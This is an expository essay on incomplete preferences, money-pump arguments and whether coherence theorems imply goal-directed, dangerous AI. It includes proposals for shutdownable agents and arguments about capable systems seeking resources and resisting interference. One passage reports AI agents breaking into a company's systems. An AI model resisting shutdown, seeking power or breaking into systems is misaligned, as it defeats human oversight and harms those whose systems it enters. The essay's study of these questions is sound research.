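Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and a similar score might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it would be little help in designing an artificial liver. Grace's reply to Shah depends on such inner preferences, which she illustrates with two couples in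 parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. We can tell the couples apart by asking them, but for an artificial agent, someone would first have to identify which parts of its workings count as preferences.

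## The view that a rational agent may leave options unranked

The money pumps for cycles and for independence assumed that the agent ranks every pair of options, a condition called completeness. Many economists and philosophers deny that rationality requires it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealisation of reality, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that all the conditions of utility theory were implausible as descriptions of people, but that only completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

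### A range for tea

Suppose $R(p)$ is a gamble that gives coffee with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. An agent that holds tea will swap it for $R(p)$ if $p$ is 0.9 or more, and if it holds $R(p)$, it will swap it for tea if $p$ is 0.6 or less. When $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, the agent keeps whichever it has. It prefers tea to $R(0.6)$ and $R(0.9)$ to tea, but it does not rank tea and $R(0.75)$ against each other. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

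This agent has no indifference probability for tea. Any utility for tea from 0.6 to 0.9 fits the agent's preferences. More questions won't narrow this range, unlike the one that bisection left earlier.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives several reasons why an agent might leave some options unranked. Someone buying a car has to weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Someone else may be unsure of their future tastes. The "agent" may also be a group that ranks one policy above another only if no member objects, which leaves many pairs unranked. It is hard to see why the car buyer must have an exact rate of exchange between safety and style that they just haven't worked out, as a critic might claim, or why it would be irrational not to have one.

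### Gaps and ties

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent or have a gap in its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), separates the two with the small-improvement test. If an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to either pot will make the agent prefer that pot, so it was indifferent before. An agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg, in which case it has a gap.

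Suppose an agent with transitive preferences ranked tea equal to $R(0.75)$, and preferred $R(0.75)$ plus a cent to $R(0.75)$ alone. It would then have to prefer the gamble plus a cent to the tea. The agent above still keeps its tea, so it isn't indifferent. But the test doesn't show why the cent fails to settle the choice, since an agent that can't notice small differences would also ignore it.

### A set of utility functions

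We can describe an agent with gaps by a set $U$ of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$ only if every function in the set does:

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad EU_u(A) \geq EU_u(B) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

For the tea drinker, every function in $U$ assigns 1 to coffee, 0 to getting nothing, and some value from 0.6 to 0.9 to tea. All of them rank $R(0.95)$ above tea. But a function that assigns 0.7 to tea ranks $R(0.75)$ above tea, and one that assigns 0.8 ranks it below, so the tea drinker has no preference between $R(0.75)$ and tea.

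According to McCarthy and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern envisaged something like this but didn't develop it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main theorem for lotteries in 2004. Leonetti restates their conditions for finitely many outcomes. Preferences must be transitive, every option must be at least as good as itself, and independence must hold. Continuity takes a form that doesn't require an indifference probability: for any four lotteries $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, the set of all $p$ for which

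$$pA + (1-p)B \succsim pC + (1-p)D$$

must include its boundary points. Preferences meet these conditions exactly when some set $U$ represents them.

The proof is geometric. By independence, a comparison of $A$ with $B$ depends only on how much more or less likely $A$ makes each outcome. With coffee, tea and nothing, two numbers are enough: the difference $d_c$ in the chance of coffee and the difference $d_t$ in the chance of tea. Consider all the pairs $(d_c, d_t)$ for which the agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$. If two pairs belong to this set, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. The set is therefore a wedge with its point at zero, and continuity ensures that it includes its edges. Linear inequalities can describe any such wedge, and for the tea drinker they are

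$$d_c + 0.6\,d_t \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d_c + 0.9\,d_t \geq 0.$$

The left-hand sides are the differences in expected utility when tea has a utility of 0.6 and when it has 0.9. With more outcomes, the wedge becomes a higher-dimensional cone, and each inequality still corresponds to a utility function.

Different sets $U$ can represent the same preferences, even with the best outcome fixed at 1 and the worst at 0. The two functions with tea at 0.6 and at 0.9 represent the same preferences as the whole range between them, because every function in between is a weighted average of the two. In general, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become the same set after we add all positive affine transformations of their members, all weighted averages of these, and all limits. For an agent with complete preferences, this reduces to the earlier result that its utility function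 is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

We can also leave out the end points and keep only the functions that give tea a value strictly between 0.6 and 0.9. This excludes the function with tea at exactly 0.6, which ranks tea equal to $R(0.6)$ although the agent strictly prefers the tea. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that we can always choose the set so that every function in it preserves all the agent's strict preferences. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had earlier used a single function of this kind. A single function always ranks tea above, below or equal to $R(0.75)$, so it can't represent the fact that the agent leaves them unranked. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

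Measuring a range for each outcome separately is not enough to recover $U$. Suppose tea's utility runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and water's from 0.1 to 0.4, but every function in $U$ puts tea exactly 0.5 above water. Compare "half tea, half nothing" with "half water, half $R(0.5)$". If tea has utility $t$, the first lottery has utility $t/2$ and the second has utility $(t - 0.5)/2 + 0.25$, which is also $t/2$, so the agent is indifferent. An agent with the same ranges whose two utilities varied independently would have a gap. To tell the two agents apart, the observer has to ask for comparisons that involve both drinks, whereas one number per drink was enough when preferences were complete.

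Leonetti proves a version of the theorem for any set of outcomes that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the set is infinite, and shows that the same conditions are not sufficient for larger sets. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a usually infinite family of utility functions for incomplete preferences over acts.

### The money pump against gaps

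The main argument for completeness as a requirement of rationality is another money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson develops. Suppose the agent holds tea. A trader offers to swap the tea for $R(0.75)$, and then to swap that gamble for tea if the agent also pays one cent. Assuming a cent is too little to create a preference, the agent has no preference in either case, so it may accept both offers and end up with its original tea and one cent less.

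The agent doesn't have to accept, though. The tea drinker described above keeps whatever it has unless it prefers the alternative, so it refuses the first swap and loses nothing. But if the trader instead offers the gamble for the tea, and then tea plus a cent for the gamble, it also refuses the first swap and so misses a free cent.

Gustafsson tries to turn the possible loss into an unavoidable one. He argues that it can't be irrational to swap the gamble for tea minus a cent, because the agent doesn't prefer the gamble, and options it can no longer reach don't matter. But making both swaps is irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. A rational agent must therefore keep its tea whenever the alternative leads to a choice between the gamble and tea minus a cent. He uses this requirement to construct a pump in which an agent with gaps can't avoid a loss without being irrational.

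Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one it previously turned down. After giving up the tea for the gamble, it refuses tea minus a cent, because it has already turned down the tea, which is better. Thornley thus rejects Gustafsson's assumption that unreachable options don't matter. Resolute choice also requires rejecting it, but the resolute agent in the previous section had to keep a gamble when it preferred tea. Here the agent has no preference between the gamble and tea minus a cent, so the policy never makes it act against a preference.

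Thornley argues that this holds in general if strict preference is transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it is giving up. Suppose the later options are $B$ and $C$, and the policy rules out $B$ because $B$ is worse than an earlier option $A$. If the agent preferred $B$ to $C$, then $C$ would also be worse than $A$, and the agent would not have moved on.

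The post's title refers to the "coherence theorems" that AI researchers had often cited as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley finds that none of the cited theorems prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relied, does mention them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions also assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences if the argument for completeness fails.

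Some commenters on the post were not persuaded. One found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a situation where a highly intelligent and economically useful system lacks it without seeming foolish. The policy shows that an agent can leave options unranked without being worse off, but not that a capable system would do so.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives the reply a more formal basis. The agent compares whole plans and picks one that is acceptable when it makes the choice and that wasn't worse, from an earlier point of view, than another acceptable plan. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty, provided it can foresee the structure of its choices. In place of full transitivity, the proof needs only that preferences never form a cycle in which each option is at least as good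 as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next.

### Whether gaps last

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them even if it can avoid losses without doing so. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer it. Together they act like a single agent with gaps in its preferences.

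| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than those two. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

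In a simplified version of the example, they have a mushroom pizza one third of the time, and somebody offers to swap it for an anchovy pizza. The rest of the time they have an anchovy pizza, and somebody offers to swap it for a pepperoni pizza.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
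| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his half the time | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

David gains nothing if both men always give up their vetoes, but both gain if David gives up his veto only half the time. The probability of anchovy then stays the same, and all of mushroom's probability moves to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this arrangement works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as long as the right swaps come up. The small-improvement test detects this pattern, as with tea, tea plus a cent, and $R(0.75)$. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking.

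Thornley objected in the comments that the argument depends on the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can reject any series of swaps when another available series is at least as good by every utility function in its set and better by at least one of them. If it knows that somebody will offer pepperoni for anchovy, it can accept the anchovy without completing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee the offer, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change.

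Wentworth replied that a real agent may look ahead and still not know which swaps will be available. Thornley thought the rule could cover this case, because an agent with probabilities for future offers can treat each present swap as a lottery over what it will lead to. But he conceded that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that does not look ahead, and that ordinary training methods might make this hard to avoid. He also accepted that an agent with gaps in its preferences may be indifferent to having them closed. Such an agent would have no incentive to close the gaps, but its preferences would give it no reason to protect them either.

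Another worry is that the policy of remembering past options gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down tea in favor of $R(0.75)$, it refuses everything worse than tea, so it acts as if it ranked the gamble above tea minus a cent. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Wentworth objected in a comment that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent still has gaps in its preferences when it picks the plan, and might pick differently if it faced the same choice again.

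Petersen also considers agents that later discover choices they hadn't foreseen. In cases without chance events, the agent remains as free to choose as before if the new choices involve only familiar options. New options can remove some of this freedom, but not all of it if the options fall into groups where the agent can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. For example, an agent that can rank drinks and hats separately, but can't rank a drink against a hat, will always have at least one drink and one hat between which it may choose freely.

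The tea drinker's options don't divide in this way, because it can rank $R(0.75)$ against $R(0.5)$ and $R(0.5)$ against tea, but not $R(0.75)$ against tea. Many ordinary pairs of unranked options are like this, because both are better than some third option, such as getting nothing. Petersen's lower limit on how many choices stay open therefore doesn't apply to them.

The dispute matters to AI researchers because gaps in a system's preferences might make it easier to switch off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one hour of good work to one hour of bad work, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each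 length is. It would then have no reason to spend effort avoiding shutdown. Wentworth's objection applies directly to this proposal, because the operators care whether the agent interferes with the shutdown button, not which plans it found acceptable beforehand.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) suggests that an agent may not need to leave options unranked to behave safely. A utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as on the resulting state of the world, so an agent with complete preferences could also care about how it gets its results.

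### What a forced choice reveals

A policy always does something, even if it only keeps what it has, so an observer who treats every choice as a preference will never find a pair of options left unranked. For the tea drinker, the preferences the observer infers depend on how the observer asks.

| What the observer does | What the agent does between 60 and 90 per cent | Recorded utility of tea |
|---|---|---|
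| Hands over tea and offers the lottery | Keeps the tea | 0.9 |
| Hands over the lottery and offers tea | Keeps the lottery | 0.6 |
| Hands over neither and demands a pick | Follows some other rule, such as taking the first option it hears | Depends on the rule |
| Accepts "no preference" as an answer | Gives that answer | 0.6 to 0.9 |

Each of the first two methods gives a single switching point, so the agent appears to have complete preferences. An observer who uses both methods will see that the two switching points conflict. Forced picks can also form a cycle, as they can for the agent that misses small differences. For example, the agent may pick tea over $R(0.75)$, $R(0.75)$ over tea plus a cent, and tea plus a cent over tea.

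The way a question is asked can presuppose complete preferences, even in a proof. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* proved that if an agent names the amount it would pay for any swap, and no series of swaps can pump it for money, its preferences must be transitive. As the commenter acknowledged, the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap has already compared every pair of options.

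Economists have developed ways to look for incomplete preferences in choice data. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility and work out what people's choices reveal about both. With suitable data, their method can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are and ways to elicit them.

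An agent's preferences may have gaps and also violate transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports finding both in the same experimental data and says that nobody has combined them in a model based on independence. Leonetti seems to have done so for lotteries with known odds. Leonetti's theorem represents preferences that need not be complete or transitive by a family of sets of utility functions. The agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$ if every set contains at least one function that does.

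If an agent always chooses between unranked options in a consistent way, no method based on its choices alone can show whether it leaves options unranked. Suppose a program has no ranking between tea and $R(p)$ for any $p$ between 0.6 and 0.9, but is coded to take tea in all these cases. A utility of 0.9 for tea then predicts its choice at every $p$ other than 0.9 itself. An observer would have to read the code to find the gap in its ranking.

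## The view that the function only redescribes the policy

A utility function can fit a program's choices without matching the ranking in its code. Some researchers go further and argue that every policy fits some utility function, even a policy with no preferences behind it. If so, we learn almost nothing about an agent from the mere fact that it maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for every policy

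Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a short construction. Take any policy that determines an action after every history. For each history $h$ and action $a$, let

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and add up these numbers over all the agent's steps. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. No agent can get more than that, so the policy maximises the total.

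Suppose a list of random numbers drives a robot's motor. Over five seconds the robot twitches, stays still twice, twitches again and stays still. If that pattern is the policy and each second that matches it earns 1, the robot gets 5, the highest possible total, while a robot that twitches every second gets 2. If the first robot then breaks down, another function of this kind fits that too by giving a utility of 1 to breaking at exactly that moment, as Shah remarked in the discussion under his post.

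If a robot flips a new coin every second to decide whether to twitch, its policy gives only the probability of a twitch. If we assign a utility of 1 to every action the robot might take, it always gets the maximum, but so does a robot that twitches 90 per cent of the time. No utility function can make a particular mixture of actions strictly best, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the utilities of its actions and can't exceed that of the best one.

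The construction needs a repair if the agent can affect how long it keeps running. Suppose a policy works for two steps and stops at the third, for a total utility of 3. Suppose also that if it were still running at the fourth step, it would work for two more steps and then stop. An agent that fails to stop at the third step gets 0 for that step, but it can then follow the policy for three more steps and reach a total of 5. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that keeping utility at 0 permanently after any departure from the policy fixes this. Failing to stop then gives a total of 2, so the policy is best again. Shah replied that he had assumed the process never ends, in which case either version works.

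Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Traders can't exploit this agent or the twitching robot in any particular way, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, because neither seems to want anything. Shah argues that such agents need not be stupid, since an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately and know how to change it, but not use any of this knowledge when it acts.

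None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no utility function over those three outcomes, but Shah's outcomes are whole histories, and an agent lives through only one. If the world is also deterministic and the agent can predict it, there are no lotteries to choose between, and transitivity is the only condition that still has much content. Shah doubts that anyone could use transitivity alone to show that AI systems are dangerous.

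In the same discussion he suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to shorten a description. A complete record of choices between every pair of 1,000 outcomes has 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 1,000 outcomes can replace it. Including lotteries over the outcomes would make the record infinite, but under the theorem's conditions 1,000 numbers can still replace it. The theorem places no limit on what those numbers are. If the outcomes are histories, the utility function isn't even a shorter description. A robot that can twitch or stay still in each of 20 seconds has 1,048,576 possible histories, each with its own utility, while a list of 20 entries describes what the robot does.

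Shah objects to the argument that a very capable system will look like an expected-utility maximiser and will therefore pursue some goal at our expense. As Grace restates the objection, some behaviour is harmless, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply danger. Shah makes a similar point about small errors. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but the result is not a catastrophe. Shah does think people are likely to build systems with goals, but he argues that this conclusion has to come from facts about people and training because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

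### Dividing outcomes until the cycle disappears

We can remove the cycle from the program's choices among A, B and C in the same way, by describing "B when A was on offer" and "B when C was on offer" as different outcomes.

| Offer | What the program takes (utility 1) | What it turns down (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A when B was on offer | B when A was on offer |
| B and C | B when C was on offer | C when B was on offer |
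| C and A | C when A was on offer | A when C was on offer |

There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so the program's answers cannot form a cycle. For the same reason, a money pump no longer shows that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. If "coffee after three swaps" differs from "coffee kept all along", the agent may have paid three cents for a sequence of drinks it likes.

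This defence makes the utilities useless for prediction. Under the coarse description, an observer who knew that the agent preferred coffee to tea and tea to water could predict that it would choose coffee over water, but under the fine description, none of the agent's answers gives any information about the others.

The philosopher John Broome studied this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who has three possible holidays. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. He can deny that this is a cycle by distinguishing two ways of staying at home:

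$$\text{home instead of Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home instead of the mountains}.$$

This order is transitive, but it commits Maurice to preferring the first kind of staying at home to the last. He can never show this preference by choosing, because a menu with both options would have to offer the mountains, so that he could turn them down, and also not offer them. Broome calls such preferences non-practical.

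Non-practical preferences also block the procedure for measuring utilities. To find the utility of "home instead of the mountains", the observer would have to ask the agent to choose between it and reference lotteries, on menus that don't include the mountains. No one can offer such a choice, because the outcome requires the mountains to be available. The theorem still requires the agent to rank these options, so an observer who divides outcomes this finely can write down a utility function but can't elicit it from the agent.

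### Which differences count

Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, and it is reasonable to care about that, then staying at home after turning them down is a different outcome from simply staying at home, and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. If not, he ought to be indifferent between the two, and his preferences are inconsistent.

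People who violate independence can be defended in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's example, they take a certain \$1 million over a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million but reverse that preference when both chances are halved. Let \$5 million have a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0, and \$1 million a utility of $m$. The first choice requires $m > 0.9$, and the second requires $m < 0.9$. But getting nothing after giving up a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If the worse outcome has a utility of −1, the first choice requires only $m > 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so a value such as 0.85 fits both choices. Wanting to avoid bitter regret seems reasonable, so Broome's rule plausibly allows this distinction.

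The rule does not allow the same for the twitching robot. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer a twitch in the fourth second to one in the fifth, so the two patterns count as the same outcome and the robot's movements show no preference between them. But the observer now has to judge what is reasonable to care about, and can't learn that from the agent's choices. Broome used this against the view, usually traced to David Hume, that reason requires only that our preferences be consistent. Without other limits on what we may prefer, he argued, consistency rules out nothing.

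James Dreier discussed the same difficulty in "Rational Preference" (1996). He agrees that behaviour alone can't show that someone's preferences are cyclic, because the Y she turned down on Monday and the Y she took on Tuesday differ at least in their date and in the alternatives available. In Shah's rough summary, Dreier's solution is to ask her. If she says that the two were the same to her, her preferences are inconsistent by her own description of the options. This avoids Broome's judgement about what is reasonable, but it works only for agents that can report how they divide up the options, which a random number generator can't do.

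Dreier also thinks it misleading to describe decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility. An agent that violates the theorem's conditions can't follow that advice, because it has no utility function whose average it could maximise. An agent that meets them doesn't need the advice, because we constructed its utility function so that expected utility matches how it already ranks its options. The useful advice is to satisfy the conditions and to check one's preferences against them.

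### Utility for states of the world

One reply to Shah is to attach utility only to states of the world at a single time, so that the route to a state doesn't matter. Ngo examined this proposal in 2019 with the example of someone who pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. If only states matter, the traveller has spent \$150 and gained nothing, but if histories matter, the traveller could have wanted the round trip itself.

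Ngo nevertheless found the restriction hard to justify, because it rules out some sensible aims. A writer may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and there may be no single snapshot that shows whether that happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, and not be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. People who want to keep promises or act honestly also care about more than how things end up.

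The restriction also excludes less than it seems to. Ngo gives three reasons:

- An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything, so every sequence of actions fits some preferences over states.
- An agent acts on its beliefs. If the observer doesn't know these, there is always some strange set of starting beliefs that makes the observed actions the best ones.
- An agent never returns to exactly the same state. After the round trip the traveller is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey.

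The first problem is probably the least serious because, as a commenter on Ngo's argument noted, exact ties between the best courses of action have probability zero if we draw reward functions at random from a continuous range. The third is harder because we have to ignore sunburn and memories to make the trip count as a circle, and nothing in the theorem requires that. Ngo concludes that "capable agents look consistent" is non-trivially true only relative to the features that people happen to find important. With that qualification, it is no longer a mathematical claim.

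Whether utility is defined over states or histories affects what we should expect of a typical agent. The AI researcher Alex Turner proved that, for most reward functions over states, an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to steer towards situations that leave it more options. In a simplified example, an agent goes through a left or a right door and then makes two moves, each with two possibilities. The four sequences of moves lead to four different rooms behind the right door, but to the same room behind the left door. If we draw a utility for each of the five rooms at random, the best room is behind the right door 80 per cent of the time. If we draw a utility for each history instead, the best history is behind the right door only half the time, because there are four histories behind each door. The tendency towards more options depends on the assumption that only the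 final room matters.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, therefore divides the argument for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning how things turn out in the future, and this needs a supporting reason. The second is that a very competent agent will seek resources and resist interference, which follows only if the first is true. An agent that wants to act at random without any planning would satisfy its desires perfectly by doing so. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But he thinks earlier writing, including Yudkowsky's, tended to assume this without argument, and that no proof rules out exceptions.

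He illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers who trade on a pretend stock market. They don't care how much play money they end the lesson with, but they love making prices show their favourite numbers, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. The reply fairly describes most markets, but it relies on competition over money. It shows that the teenagers would lose control of prices, but it doesn't show that they would come to want money.

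### What training selects for

A second reply is that, although every policy fits some utility function, policies are not all equally likely to exist. Wei Dai suggested treating histories as different outcomes only if the processes that produce agents distinguish between them. Nobody designs or selects a robot for one random pattern of twitches over another, so histories that differ only in those patterns count as one outcome. No utility function over these outcomes can then single out the robot's pattern. Ngo replied that this makes the argument depend on facts about which goals we expect agents to have. If we know those facts, he thinks, arguments from consistency add little.

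Yudkowsky made the case from selection more forcefully in a comment under Shah's post in 2026. He argues that reinforcement learning in environments that grade later results penalizes strategies that go round in circles, and that natural selection does the same to animals. One can describe an agent that values circular trades above everything else, but training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky thinks Shah's objection misses this argument entirely. As evidence, he points out that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July. He says systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to manage it.

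Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, multiplied by 0.9 for every step the delivery takes. An agent that first goes round a loop of three steps gets $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, times the reward of one that goes directly. Training therefore favours the direct route whatever we say about utility functions over histories. It has no such effect on habits that don't slow the agent down, such as a harmless twitch, because the reward is the same with or without them. It also doesn't directly correct loops in situations that never occur in training.

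So the argument supports consistency about whatever the training grades, in situations like those the training covers. The theorem alone supports much less. The argument still leaves open what the agent values, because many reward functions fit the behaviour that survives training. The Hugging Face case is evidence that trained systems can pursue a result through many steps, but it doesn't show that all of their behaviour fits one utility function over states.

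Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky had now supplied the missing first part of the argument, a forecast that developers will keep training systems over long tasks and grading the results. Byrnes finds this forecast reasonable. Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether the term "coherence arguments" had always covered such forecasts. By then Shah also thought it more likely than before that ordinary deep reinforcement learning would produce powerful systems. This made him expect such systems to have goals, though he did not think it clear that the method leads to this. Yudkowsky had earlier put the probability at 75 per cent that any agent capable enough to threaten humanity's survival would have been through strong and general optimisation, so the argument from selection might not apply to every powerful agent.

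### A function simpler than the policy

The function in Shah's construction contains the whole policy, so one could require a genuine utility function to be simpler than the behaviour it explains. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test. One program could print "twitch" at the right moments. Another could model the whole world, work out the effects of every possible twitch, and pick whichever leads to what actually happens, but it would be longer and predict nothing more.

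The choice of programming language matters here too, but translating between any two languages adds at most a fixed length, so the verdicts can differ only by a limited amount. The post also offers a practical version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by modelling it as a maximiser. For example, we could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but asking what we would do to win is much quicker.

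Shah objected to the practical version, arguing that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. A defender replied that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that a system is more dangerous when our best model of it describes a more powerful maximiser. Another reader objected that we may have to work out what a new system will do to find out whether it counts as a maximiser, and by then we can check directly whether it will deceive us.

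The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has a more mathematical approach. To measure how well a policy $\pi$ serves a utility function $U$, she asks how often a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr\big[\text{a random policy gets at least as much expected utility as } \pi\big].$$

A candidate utility function is then plausible if the policy scores highly on it and the function has a short description. Suppose a mouse reaches some cheese by taking the one correct turn at each of 20 forks in a maze. If random policies flip a coin at every fork, one in $2^{20}$ does as well, so the mouse scores 20 bits. In a language where "reach the cheese" takes 5 bits to describe, the score exceeds the function's description length by 15 bits. The robot that twitches in a random pattern for 20 seconds also scores 20 bits on Shah's function. But that function has to include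 the pattern, which takes 20 bits to describe, so the difference is zero.

If coin flips generated the random policies, an agent that always picks the action starting with "A" would score 20 bits after 20 choices between two actions. That is too high, because "pick A" is a short description of its behaviour. Kosoy's random policies come from random programs instead. A short program produces the same behaviour, so random programs produce it fairly often and the agent's score stays low.

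The requirement that the function be much simpler than the policy also depends on how we measure complexity. If we know the environment and the utility function, a short program can find a best policy by searching through every policy. So unless we limit how long programs may run, the best policy is never much more complex than the utility function and the environment together. With such a limit, the mouse's turns may be hard to produce quickly without knowledge of the maze, while "reach the cheese" remains easy to state.

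This approach assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which rules out some of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found, such as a planner that always does the opposite of what it wants. The assumption is reasonable for a mouse that finds the cheese every time, but for the person who eats cake every evening and regrets it, it favours the conclusion that they want the cake. The agent need not be perfect, though. One defender of this approach gave the example of a chess program that sometimes uses crude rules of thumb to save time and sometimes searches ten moves ahead. Its utility function is still to win, even though not all of its decisions are the best ones.

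Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently successful policy fits essentially one utility function. Frank_R questioned this in two ways in Alignment Forum exchanges collected in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*. Frank_R first noted that applying an increasing function to all the utilities, such as squaring them, leaves the maximum where it was. Kosoy replied that this changes the expected utilities under various probability distributions, so the altered function is not equivalent. Frank_R also suggested that one might change the function slightly at a point far from anything the policy does. Kosoy agreed and called the conjecture as stated "obviously false".

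Her counterexample needs only one unused action. Suppose an agent always turns right at a fork, which has a utility of 1. One function assigns 0.3 and 0.6 to two places on the left. Another gives 0 to everything on the left. Turning right is best under both, so the policy can't tell us which function is the agent's. Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

| Repair | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
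| Let utility depend only on what the agent observes | We can no longer assign 0 just because the agent turned left |
| Use what Kosoy calls strictly instrumental reward functions, which tie reward to the state of the environment | The turn itself again has no utility, only where it leads |
| Compare the two functions only along the paths the policy takes | The functions agree there, and we learn nothing about the left |
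| Require the policy to be the best even after actions it never takes | The policy must pick the better place if it ever finds itself on the left |

Kosoy herself doubted whether the third repair would be enough for a system meant to learn a person's goals and pursue them better than the person could. The fourth repair does not exclude the counterexample on its own. If everything on the left has a utility of 0, all actions there are equally good, so the policy passes the test under both functions. We would also have to require that some continuations on the left be better than others. Kosoy also noted that it is unclear how to extend this repair to suboptimal policies.

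### Cause or summary

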